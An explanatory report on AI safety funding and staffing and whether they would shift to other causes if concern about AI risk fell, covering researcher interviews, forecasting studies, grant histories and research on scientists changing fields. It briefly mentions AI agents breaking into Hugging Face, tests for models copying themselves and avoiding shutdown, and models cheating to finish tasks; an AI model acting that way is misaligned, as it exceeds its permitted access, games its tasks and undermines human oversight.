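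Future growth in funding may depend even less on anyone's beliefs. Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Chen notes that one of them, Anthropic, has since done so. Donors who hold such shares could become more sceptical of AI risk and still give more to AI safety than before, because they have more to give.

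### What would make researchers stop

Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said in 2019 that he would probably not be working on AI safety if he thought AGI had less than a 30% chance of arriving within 50 years. He believed that many of his peers felt similarly. He expected some technology to change the world radically within a century, and he wanted to work on whichever came first. If it wasn't AGI, it might be whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. So longer timelines would have moved him to another speculative technology, and nothing in his answer suggests that he was likely to switch to a problem like malaria.

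He would also have stopped if the world was going to do enough alignment research without him. That could happen if the problem turned out to be easy, if companies had to solve it to build better AI, or if misaligned systems did enough survivable damage to alarm everyone in time. OpenAI's agents did some damage of that kind when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. People still disagree about whether companies and governments will respond adequately.

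Shlegeris found it hard to imagine a technical argument that would convince him alignment was solved, just as he found it hard to imagine one that would convince him an operating system was secure. But he would stop working on it if Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Dario Amodei all thought it was solved. They are nowhere near agreeing on that. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and Christiano warned in 2026 of a near-term loss of control. Shlegeris went on to lead Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

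In November 2023 another worried writer, who put the chance of disaster within 50 years at 5% to 20%, listed more reasons to stop. The writer would worry less about the danger itself if AI progress stalled for years, if someone found a cheap and practical method of alignment, or if the clever people now warning about AI stopped doing so. The list also included certain doom, because the best remaining option would then be to help people and animals already alive.

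Other items would apply even if the danger stayed the same. The writer might give up after failing to find a job in a supposedly neglected field, or after losing trust in the people in it. Someone later counting departures from the field could mistake these for a loss of concern. The writer also planned to reconsider once the field was no longer neglected. A few hundred people worked on alignment at the time, and the number has since grown. But the writer suspected that every increase in research on AI's abilities calls for more research on alignment, in which case a larger field could still be too small.

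Both people made these predictions about themselves while they still believed the danger was serious, and neither saw their conditions being met. Naming a threshold was easy then. A better test is what researchers did when they already thought the problem would probably be solved.

The research group AI Impacts interviewed four people with that view, and one of them, Rohin Shah, summarised the conversations in the Alignment Newsletter. All four found the traditional arguments for AI risk fairly unconvincing. Shah expected developers to notice problems early and fix them, because nobody wants to build AI that works against its makers. He thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. Adam Gleave thought there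 was only a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as MIRI suggested.

None of the three thought this was a reason to leave. Christiano believed a concerted effort could cut the risk from his estimate of 10% to 5%, which made the work very valuable because so few people were doing it. Gleave reasoned that several organisations were trying hard to build transformative technology, and that the field wasn't doing enough careful engineering to make it reliable. Shah, Gleave and Shlegeris were all still working on AI safety in 2025. Christiano's warning in 2026 shows that he has become more worried.

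The fourth, the economist Robin Hanson, thought AGI was probably centuries away and that effort would achieve much more once people had a concrete design to work on. He suggested that about a hundred people should keep an eye on the problem and that the rest of the resources should be saved for later. He also worried that confident predictions of doom from the field's thousands of "fans" might teach the public to ignore later warnings. Shah agreed with nearly all of this, though he recognised that it was partly an argument against his own job. The hundred people Hanson suggested would be less than a tenth of the 1,100 McAleese counted in 2025.

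Three researchers with relatively low estimates of AI risk continued their work. But their estimates were still about 10%, which Neel Nanda calls ridiculously high, and their field was tiny. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what a researcher would do with a 1% estimate in a crowded field. AI Impacts also interviewed people whose views on AI safety were already well known, so it was unlikely to include an optimist who had quietly left for another career.

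### How far arguments move people

Debate has not done much to lower estimates of AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and superforecasters together to argue about threats to humanity and offered rewards for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they started. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for this work and called it the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

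The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive format, which Open Philanthropy funded. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading, forecasting and talking. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31.

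| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate fell by a fifth, and argument may not explain even that drop. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. A fall of a fifth would also move little money. In the allocation example with η = 1, it lowers AI's best share from 75% to 71%.

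The two groups were closer than the table suggests. The worried group gave a median probability of 40% to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. One sceptic thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Sceptics like this could persuade others that the risk is lower without wanting to cut the field's budget.

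Events could shift estimates more than argument. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Individual estimates could move much further. For at least half of the worried group, some question was roughly as informative as one that would give a person who starts at 25% a one in five chance of dropping to about 6%, and would otherwise raise their estimate to about 30%. The fall to 6% would be proportionally larger than the drop for which the Future Fund offered $500,000.

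For both groups, another of the most informative questions was whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence has appeared. Shlegeris's list of four names works the same way. If many people in the field follow the views of a few others, concern could hold steady for years and then fall quickly once those few change their minds.

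Partial changes of view seem normal when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars from other fields who had taken part in such collaborations. About a third said that beliefs had shifted, a quarter said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

People new to the subject change their minds more easily. Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after Soares gave a talk on his book and answered questions (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Of the 89 people who completed both polls, 61% gave the same answer twice, and the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs.

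The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The talk also raised estimates, so it can't show how people respond to reassurance. But if the pattern holds in both directions, reassuring arguments would first reduce the number of people entering the field, and most people already in it would stay.

### People who changed cause

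Many people change their minds about which problem matters most. The best records of this come from effective altruism, a movement centred on comparing ways to do good, which supplied many of the AI safety field's early staff and donors. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question had changed their preferred cause since joining the movement. Of those who gave details, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. More than half of the switchers now favoured the long-term future and preventing catastrophes, a category that includes AI risk.

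Far fewer people had switched to global poverty. Of those who chose it as their top cause in 2019, 84% had never changed causes. Highly engaged members were more likely than others to have switched, which matters because they are also more likely to take jobs in the causes they favour.

In the 2024 round of the survey, AI risk tied for first place with global health and poverty. Of the respondents, 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health. Since 2022, support had risen only for AI risk and animal welfare.

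These figures show that a community can redirect its attention within a few years, but almost all the evidence concerns movement towards AI. Few people had started with AI by 2019, so few could have left it. The survey also misses people who leave the movement. Members whose interest had declined often gave a difference over causes as the reason, so some people who prioritised global poverty probably dropped out instead of changing their minds. Their absence would make the survey overstate how many members had converted. People's preferred causes also may not match their work. A respondent can rank AI first while working as an accountant, or rank malaria first while finishing a contract at an AI laboratory.

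### A move to other AI problems

In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, argued that the movement should take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. Besides the risk that AI seizes power, he listed the risk that a few people use AI to seize it, the character and welfare of AI systems, AI's effects on public reasoning, and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of the movement's people should work on causes outside its traditional list for now, rising to 30% or more, while work on AI safety, pandemics, global health and animals continued.

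MacAskill's argument is mainly about crowding. He estimates that the movement and the AI safety field devote between 10 and 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to the danger of extreme concentration of power, even after adjusting for quality. He thinks the neglected problems are, taken together, at least as important. People can accept this without becoming less worried about losing control of AI, and MacAskill says that several people with much higher risk estimates than his agree with him. He concedes that the argument looks weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because preventing it would then matter more than anything else. Lower risk estimates would therefore remove one of the main objections to his plan, and people could move to these other AI problems before they moved to malaria.

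People might have trouble finding work in the newer areas, which have few organisations that could hire them. AI safety has established training programmes, and MacAskill notes that some employers offer starting pay of around $1m a year, including shares, for technical safety research. He expected most people to take other jobs at first and switch when the newer areas were more developed.

He later asked participants at the Existential Security Summit how they would assign a highly capable person who could do productive work on any problem. The sixteen people who answered collectively ranked the concentration of human power through AI first and the risk from power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on reasoning and coordination tied for third with the governance of a world after AGI, and biological risk came fifth.

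MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed by who chose to fill in the form. The options also included neither global health nor animal welfare, so nobody could vote to leave for those causes. The question was about a hypothetical person who could work on anything, so it didn't account for the burden of retraining.

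## How money and people have moved within AI safety

Concern about AI has mostly risen since 2015, so the field's grant and staff records mainly show growth. They also cover some setbacks. A major funder collapsed in 2022, several lines of research lost their main sponsors, and in 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

### Growth from 2015 to 2026

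In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk gave the institute $10m that year. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, also started funding AI safety in 2015, though its contribution was small at first.

| Year | Open Philanthropy's funding | What the figure covers |
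|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m | Technical safety |
| 2016 | $6.6m | Technical safety |
| 2017 | $43.2m | Technical safety, including $30m for OpenAI |
| 2021 | $81.7m | Technical safety |
| 2023 | about $46m | AI safety grants |
| 2024 | $168m | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351m | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

On these figures, funding fell by almost half between 2021 and 2023 and then nearly quadrupled in a year. Both changes largely reflect how grants are counted. Open Philanthropy often funds several years at once, as it did in 2021 with $11m over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the whole sum counts towards the year of the grant. The definitions also change. For technical safety alone, the 2024 total was $28m according to the public grants database and about $50m according to Open Philanthropy. Comparing that $28m with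 the $81.7m for 2021 would misleadingly suggest that Open Philanthropy had cut AI safety funding by two thirds.

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, fits a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. The totals rose by about $9m a year, but the line accounts for only about 42% of the variation between years. The typical grant showed no sign of getting larger. Because the totals vary so much, a drop of $30m in a single year would be weak evidence that anyone had lost interest.

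AI safety has become a higher priority for Open Philanthropy, judging by its share of the funder's giving. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that through 2022 about 70% of its money went to global health and wellbeing, which includes farm animals, and 30% to its longtermist areas, of which AI was only one. AI safety made up roughly 12% of everything the funder had given by the end of 2024. In 2025 it made up about a third of the roughly $1 billion that Berger reported for all causes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The 2025 figure uses a broader definition of AI safety, which exaggerates the rise but doesn't account for all of it.

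Most of the new money comes from long-standing supporters. Manifund said that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders of 2026 had long been in the field, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newcomers. Some funders announced an interest but never followed through. For example, the Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20m a year to AI safety, but that money seems not to have arrived.

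Newcomers mattered more in the movement of people. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, held more than 25 private conversations in early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers who work on catastrophic risks. Todd (2024) wrote in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* that the number of people in AI safety had grown a great deal, partly because existing organisations had redirected effort and partly because new people had arrived after AI became prominent. He didn't estimate how much each contributed. His example of redirected effort was Rethink Priorities, which had started an AI policy think tank. An organisation can open an AI team without closing anything else, so this example doesn't establish that another cause lost staff.

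Other remarks in the same report suggest that some causes did lose out. Todd's impression was that more than 60% of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risks went to AI or problems that follow from it, and that even people working on biological risks were focusing on the overlap between biology and AI. Nuclear security got almost nothing from the movement. Some groups that used to recruit for effective altruism had begun talking directly about AI safety because that drew more people.

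Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. He stepped down in 2023 to work on AI safety full-time.

More recently, AI has become a subject within other causes. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10m to $30m for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's notice *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The call excludes projects that only build AI tools for health. A health economist who wins one of these grants could spend the next three years on AI policy and still be recorded as a global health researcher.

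### The collapse of FTX

In 2022, AI safety lost one of its largest donors for a reason unrelated to AI. The FTX Future Fund, which ran the first of the two prize contests on AI risk, opened in February and was gone by November. The cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and prosecutors accused the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing customers' money. The fund's staff resigned and warned that grantees were unlikely to receive what the fund had promised.

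By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had spent $132m on 262 grants and investments across all its causes, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Estimates of how much went to AI safety range from about $19m to $32m. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530m to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500m of that was an investment in a single company, Anthropic. Nonprofits and university researchers shared the rest.

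At least 20 researchers at leading universities had been awarded grants of more than $100,000 each for work on AI and other subjects. Some never got the money, and others were trying to return it before a court could order them to.

Open Philanthropy could not easily replace all this, because its available assets had fallen by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Karnofsky warned that Open Philanthropy would have far more applicants and fund a smaller proportion of them. It paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism for about a month and a half while it worked out a new standard for grants.

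To set that standard, Karnofsky and his team leads ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's. They then worked out how much the funder could spend each year without exhausting its capital for 20 to 50 years, and set a cutoff in the ranking that fit this budget. About 40% of their own past spending was comfortably above the cutoff. Another 30% would qualify only under certain conditions, for instance if a grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky (2023) suggested 55% as a single figure in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

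A funder that was as worried about AI as before would have turned down nearly half of its recent grants, by value. Karnofsky expected to end support for more projects than usual, but to give them enough notice to plan. He also expected total spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other backer. An organisation that lost its grant in 2023 may therefore have lost it to a stronger applicant in the same field.

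Open Philanthropy invited FTX's former grantees to apply for replacement funding. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland received $350,000 over three years to study how neural networks generalise to cases unlike those they were trained on. Another $753,162 helped individual grantees with career transitions. Jaan Tallinn was the main backer of a new $5m scheme, Lightspeed Grants. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $18m in 2022, and estimates for 2023 range from $33m to $42m. Redwood Research had received $6.6m from FTX in July 2022. Open Philanthropy, already a funder, gave it another $5.3m in 2023.

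Nobody seems to have tracked how many of the grantees stayed in AI safety. The career grants show that some people had to change their plans, but a "transition" can be into the field as well as out of it. By early 2024, Todd was hearing of an influx of junior people and a shortage of managers to train them, while donors had less money than before. This influx makes a large net loss of people unlikely. But ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed, and the newcomers it attracted could have masked a fair number of departures.

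### A reallocation that needed no change of belief

The crash also led Open Philanthropy to review how it divided its money between causes, starting at the end of 2022. It concluded that the next dollar should tend to go to catastrophic risks, as long as good enough projects were available. Berger (2024) gave three reasons in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, and only the last concerned views of AI.

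The first was that the funder had less to spend. Its global health and wellbeing projects were all about equally good, so raising the minimum standard slightly excluded many of them. Its projects on catastrophic risks varied much more, and the best were so far above the standard that they would still be funded after a large budget cut. In the allocation example's terms, η is low for global health and high for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had already applied this reasoning to global health. When markets fell in 2022, it gave GiveWell's charities $350m instead of the $500m it had tentatively planned.

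If Berger is right, a lower risk estimate would also move less money out of AI safety than the larger swings in that example suggest.

The second reason was that the field had become less crowded. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, so the fund's collapse more than halved the total funding Open Philanthropy expected for the field. Its default assumption (η = 1) was that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding. The next dollar was therefore more than twice as valuable, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to give more.

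Finally, rapid progress in AI had led Berger to expect it to change the world more than he had previously thought. Governments had also become more willing to act, which made the work more tractable.

Coefficient Giving's grants for catastrophic risks hardly grew in 2023, because it first had to hire people to make them. By 2026 it could act much faster. It approved $10m for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

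The FTX episode is probably too encouraging a guide to what would happen if concern about AI risk fell. The remaining donors still believed AI was dangerous, so they saw good projects that had lost their funding as bargains. If they had stopped worrying, they would have had much less reason to fund them.

### The renamed government institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 from a taskforce with £100m in initial funding. The United States set one up soon afterwards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

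The British government said at the time that the change would focus the institute on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its remit, but neither topic was ever part of the central risk.

The institute continued its work on controlling AI under its new name. In July 2025 it signed a joint paper with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on preserving people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. It also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27m. Manifund lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences among the fund's backers.

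The American change went further. The Trump administration had already repealed President Biden's order on AI in January 2025. When it renamed the institute CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said national security had for too long been a pretext for regulation and censorship. CAISI was to test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, examine foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome rules abroad. Loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens, so the new wording gave the institute less reason to study it.

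Some of that research still gets federal money. CAISI now works with the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation on AI Forge, a programme for university research on interpretability (how models work inside), control and robustness. Its current round offers one-year awards of about $1.5m.

The published funding figures don't show whether either institute shrank, because they don't compare spending before and after the change of name. Britain's institute has had a budget of about £50m a year, and the American one received $10m in 2024. The best-supported reading is that the British government narrowed its institute's remit but kept the part relevant to this question, while the American government became openly less sympathetic to regulation but continued to test for some severe dangers. Neither case shows government researchers leaving AI safety for another problem.

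### Research directions that lost ground

Some kinds of AI safety research have declined even as the field grew. One writer compiled a history of the field from 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, important papers and the founding of organisations. The writer sorted these events into 18 directions. Work on theoretical foundations and broad strategy made up 67% of the events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onwards. Technical safety work rose to about 60%.

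The older directions produced about as many recorded events in the latest period as in the early one. They accounted for six of the nine events (67%) in the early period and about five of the 82 events other than grants (6%) in the latest. Their share fell because the rest of the field grew.

Even this comparison is rough, because the compiler covered recent years in far more detail and warns that event counts partly reflect that effort. The grant records also have gaps. The compiler concluded that scientific attention to interpretability ran far ahead of funding, because the records contain only about $1m for it. But one Open Philanthropy grant for interpretability, made to the research group EleutherAI in November 2023, was worth $2.6m, more than that entire total.

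**Agent foundations** is the clearest case of a research area losing its main institution. Its researchers use mathematics to study how an ideal decision-maker would reason, hoping to understand powerful AI before anyone builds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up this work in 2013, when it shifted from public outreach to mathematics. By 2020 it seemed likely that advanced AI would come from large neural networks, which researchers could study directly, and donors found abstract theory less convincing. In 2024 MIRI shifted from research to communications and policy.

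MIRI's leaders left research because they had come to expect that alignment research would not succeed in time. They were no less worried about AI than before, and they wanted governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. They stayed in the field, where two of them wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Some theoretical research continues on a smaller scale. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, received more than 100 applications in its first round in 2026 and awarded $132,000 to eight of them. People may therefore still want to work on a research direction after it loses its main sponsor, but few can make a living from it.

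The Future of Humanity Institute, the best-known institution working on **broad strategy**, closed in April 2024. Nick Bostrom had founded it at Oxford in 2005. The closure followed years of administrative conflict with the university's philosophy faculty, so it isn't good evidence that people had stopped caring about the subject.

Learning from human feedback disappeared from the safety field because it succeeded. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which then became a standard way to prepare commercial models. A keyword search finds 25 papers on it and related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. A researcher who worked on it throughout could have moved from AI safety to ordinary machine learning without changing jobs.

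Some attention within AI safety has also moved away from alignment. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observed that longtermists now worried more about a few people seizing power with AI, and less about AI killing everyone. She asked people around her why. One reason was that alignment looked more promising than it had ten years earlier. Language models understand vague requests fairly well, and when they do pursue other goals, those tend to be understandable, such as cheating to finish a task. Many people also work on alignment now, so one more may add less. The other reasons were that the speed of AI progress might let a few people prepare to take control before governments could adapt, and that American politics seemed less able to restrain them.

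The shift Hutchinson described is the closest precedent in the field's history for the reallocation at issue here. Some people became less worried about losing control of AI and turned to another AI problem. But Hutchinson was giving her impression and did not count jobs or grants. She suspected that some of the change came from people, including herself, going along with the general mood. A commenter agreed with her about the previous two years but thought longtermists had been unusually focused on extinction just before then. If so, part of the shift was a return to normal. Hutchinson wrote in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and concern about control rose again.

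### Which money could move to another cause

How far a loss of concern would benefit other causes depends on who holds the money.

| Who holds the money | Examples | Where it could most easily go |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who support many causes | Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic | Another cause they already fund |
| Funds for AI or technology risks | Astralis Foundation, Transformative AI Fund | Another AI problem |
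| Companies | OpenAI, Nvidia | Products or other research |
| Governments | Britain, Canada, Australia | Other public spending |

If Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz decided that AI was safe, Coefficient Giving could move their money to global health with little new setup, because GiveWell already finds and checks projects there. GiveWell made $418m in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1bn this year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

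Coefficient Giving's main donors, a couple, would decide whether to move their money to other problems. Berger explained that the organisation recommends grants but doesn't control the couple's wealth, and that since 2023 they have taken a closer part in some decisions. Berger also reported more than $200m from other donors in 2025. Coefficient Giving now collects money in 13 funds for particular subjects, and donors to the AI fund may not want their gifts spent on another cause, such as bed nets.

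Its staff would find it harder to move. Manifund counted 119 staff who work on grants, 43 of them on AI-focused teams. The AI staff are valuable because they know the field's researchers and projects, and little of that knowledge would help them judge a malaria programme. A new grantmaker on the AI teams could expect to direct more than $30m in grants in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

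Funds with a narrower purpose have less freedom to redirect their money. The Astralis Foundation pools gifts from more than a dozen donors specifically to make advanced AI secure and beneficial. If its managers stopped believing in that purpose, they could fund a different AI problem or stop raising money, but switching to animal welfare would betray the donors' trust. The donors could still give their next gift to something else.

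The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, but its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, concentrates more on AI than it did. The old fund gave $5m to $6m a year until 2024, to biosecurity and other long-term problems as well as AI, then only $1.2m in 2025. Its managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. About $2.8m of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9m to the new fund. Several managers planned to carry on as part-time grantmakers elsewhere. The falling totals and the closure, taken alone, would therefore give a misleading impression of a retreat from AI safety.

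The money AI companies spend on safety is the least likely to reach another cause. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team the following May, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, and the computing power stayed with OpenAI, so no other cause gained from the closure.

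Some company support can't be converted into cash. Nvidia has committed computing time, which it values at $250m over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Other computer scientists could use that time, but it can't be used to buy medicine.

Government money became important around 2023. The 323-event history lists about $339m in government commitments, including about $159m for the British institute and its programmes, compared with $415m from philanthropists since the field began. Many of the government figures, such as Canada's C$50m over five years, are budgets for several years ahead rather than money already spent, so the two totals aren't quite comparable. These multi-year budgets could keep researchers employed for a while after ministers lost interest. When they ran out, the money would return to general budgets, where AI safety competes with schools,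 defence and other research.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

The largest future donors to AI safety may be people who became rich from AI. By one estimate, Anthropic's founders, employees and early investors have pledged or intend to donate $100bn to $200bn, although the founders' pledges are not legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220bn. Because much of these donors' wealth is in AI companies, news that changes the case for AI safety may also change how much they can give.

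The donor from the allocation example, with η = 1, starts with a budget of $100m a year. The donor's weight for AI falls from 15 to 3, while the weight for everything else stays at 5. For illustration, we assume the budget halves if AI proves disappointing and doubles if AI proves both powerful and safe.

| What happens | Total budget | AI safety | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $100m | $75m | $25m |
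| AI disappoints | $50m | $19m | $31m |
| AI is powerful and safe | $200m | $75m | $125m |

If AI disappoints, AI safety loses $56m but other causes gain only $6m, because the other $50m is lost when the donor's shares fall in value. If AI turns out to be powerful and safe, other causes gain $100m and AI safety loses nothing, even though its share of the budget has halved. A study that measured only the money leaving AI safety would find $56m in the first case and none in the second, although the donor's priorities changed by the same amount in both.

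A crash might hurt AI safety less than in this example. The example assumes that returns fall at the same rate everywhere, but Open Philanthropy found in 2022 that its best projects on catastrophic risks could survive a cut that many health projects could not. Moskovitz has also been selling Meta shares for years to spread his risk, and diversifying in this way weakens the link between donors' beliefs about AI and their budgets.

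The OpenAI Foundation could shift its spending among its existing programmes. It funds life sciences and civil society as well as "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models. By September 2026 it had announced $815m in commitments across all its work. In June it had described just over $130m of AI resilience grants as close to final. If its leaders decided that AI was under control, curing diseases would be an obvious alternative use for the money.

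AI wealth may also influence what donors believe. A donor with a fortune in AI shares has a financial reason to think the technology is safe, and is likely to have the most to give when that view is popular. Some funders try to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures sometimes invest in AI and biosecurity companies, but they give the shares away by default because they also fund work on AI policy.

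The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. The charity expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Their value depends on how the companies perform, so a collapse in the value of AI could reduce funding for malaria prevention too.

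## What happens when scientists change direction

Researchers can't switch causes as easily as donors can, because researchers have to learn a new subject, find new colleagues and win over funders who don't know their work. Economists have measured how hard it is for scientists to change direction across science as a whole, though apparently not yet in AI safety.

The largest study is *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), in which Hill, Yin and colleagues examined 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. For each one they calculated a pivot size, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the paper lies from its author's earlier work. They counted how often the new paper cited each journal (list a) and how often the author's papers from the previous three years had cited each journal (list b). Then

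pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if the lists have no journal in common.

Suppose an author's recent papers cited a machine learning journal 30 times and a statistics journal 40 times. The new paper cites the statistics journal three times and a virology journal four times. The lists are (30, 40, 0) and (0, 3, 4), so the similarity is 120 / (50 × 5) = 0.48, and the pivot size is 0.52. If the new paper cited only the virology journal, the pivot size would be 1.

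Three cases from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had modelled urban crime scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the spread of COVID-19. Another, who had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines, scored 0.51 for a paper on a COVID-19 vaccine. A third, who had already worked on a related coronavirus in camels, scored 0.18.

Hill and colleagues measured how far each paper pivoted from its researchers' earlier work, and counted it as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Journals accepted nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots within five years, but only about two thirds of those with the largest. Investors also placed a lower value on patents that were further from the inventor's previous work, judging by how the owner's share price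 moved on the day of issue.

Part of this gap reflects who changes direction, since people struggling in one subject may be the most likely to try another. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, the link between pivot size and hits was 45% weaker when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author. The link was even weaker, but still present, when they compared papers by the same author in the same journal.

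Citations are also a poor measure of how much good a paper does. A mediocre paper on a neglected disease might help more people than a famous one on a crowded topic. But the penalty is large enough to matter to someone choosing between causes. Hill and colleagues sorted science into 22 broad fields and found that papers in a field new to their author have an average pivot size of about 0.7 instead of 0.5. They roughly estimate that this cuts the chance of a hit by about 40%. The penalty has grown over time in most fields.

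### When a line of research loses value

Researchers usually choose when to change direction, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change from the reasons for it. Hill and colleagues therefore studied what happened after journals retracted papers that other scientists had been building on. A retraction lowers the value of a line of work that people have already spent years on, and a fall in concern about AI could do the same to safety research.

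The study began with 13,455 retracted papers and identified 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction. It excluded the people who wrote the retracted papers, because the scandal could have damaged their careers directly. The comparison group was 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate. The study then compared how each group's work changed after the retraction.

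Hill and colleagues also ran a smaller version of their study in psychology. In 2015, a large project had repeated 100 studies from 2008 and failed to reproduce the results of 64. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of those 64.

| Affected researchers | Number | Change in pivot size | Change in hit rate | Change in hit rate, first two years of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
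| Cited a retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 points | −0.7 points |
| Cited a retracted paper at least twice | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Repeatedly cited a failed psychology study | 843 | +0.014 | −1.5 points | −1.9 points |

After a retraction, other scientists may also stop citing the affected researchers' older papers. This lowers the older papers' citation counts and hides some of the later decline, so Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis using only citations from the first two years after publication, and found larger losses. Researchers who had cited a retracted paper more than once, and had probably relied on it more, changed direction more and had larger losses.

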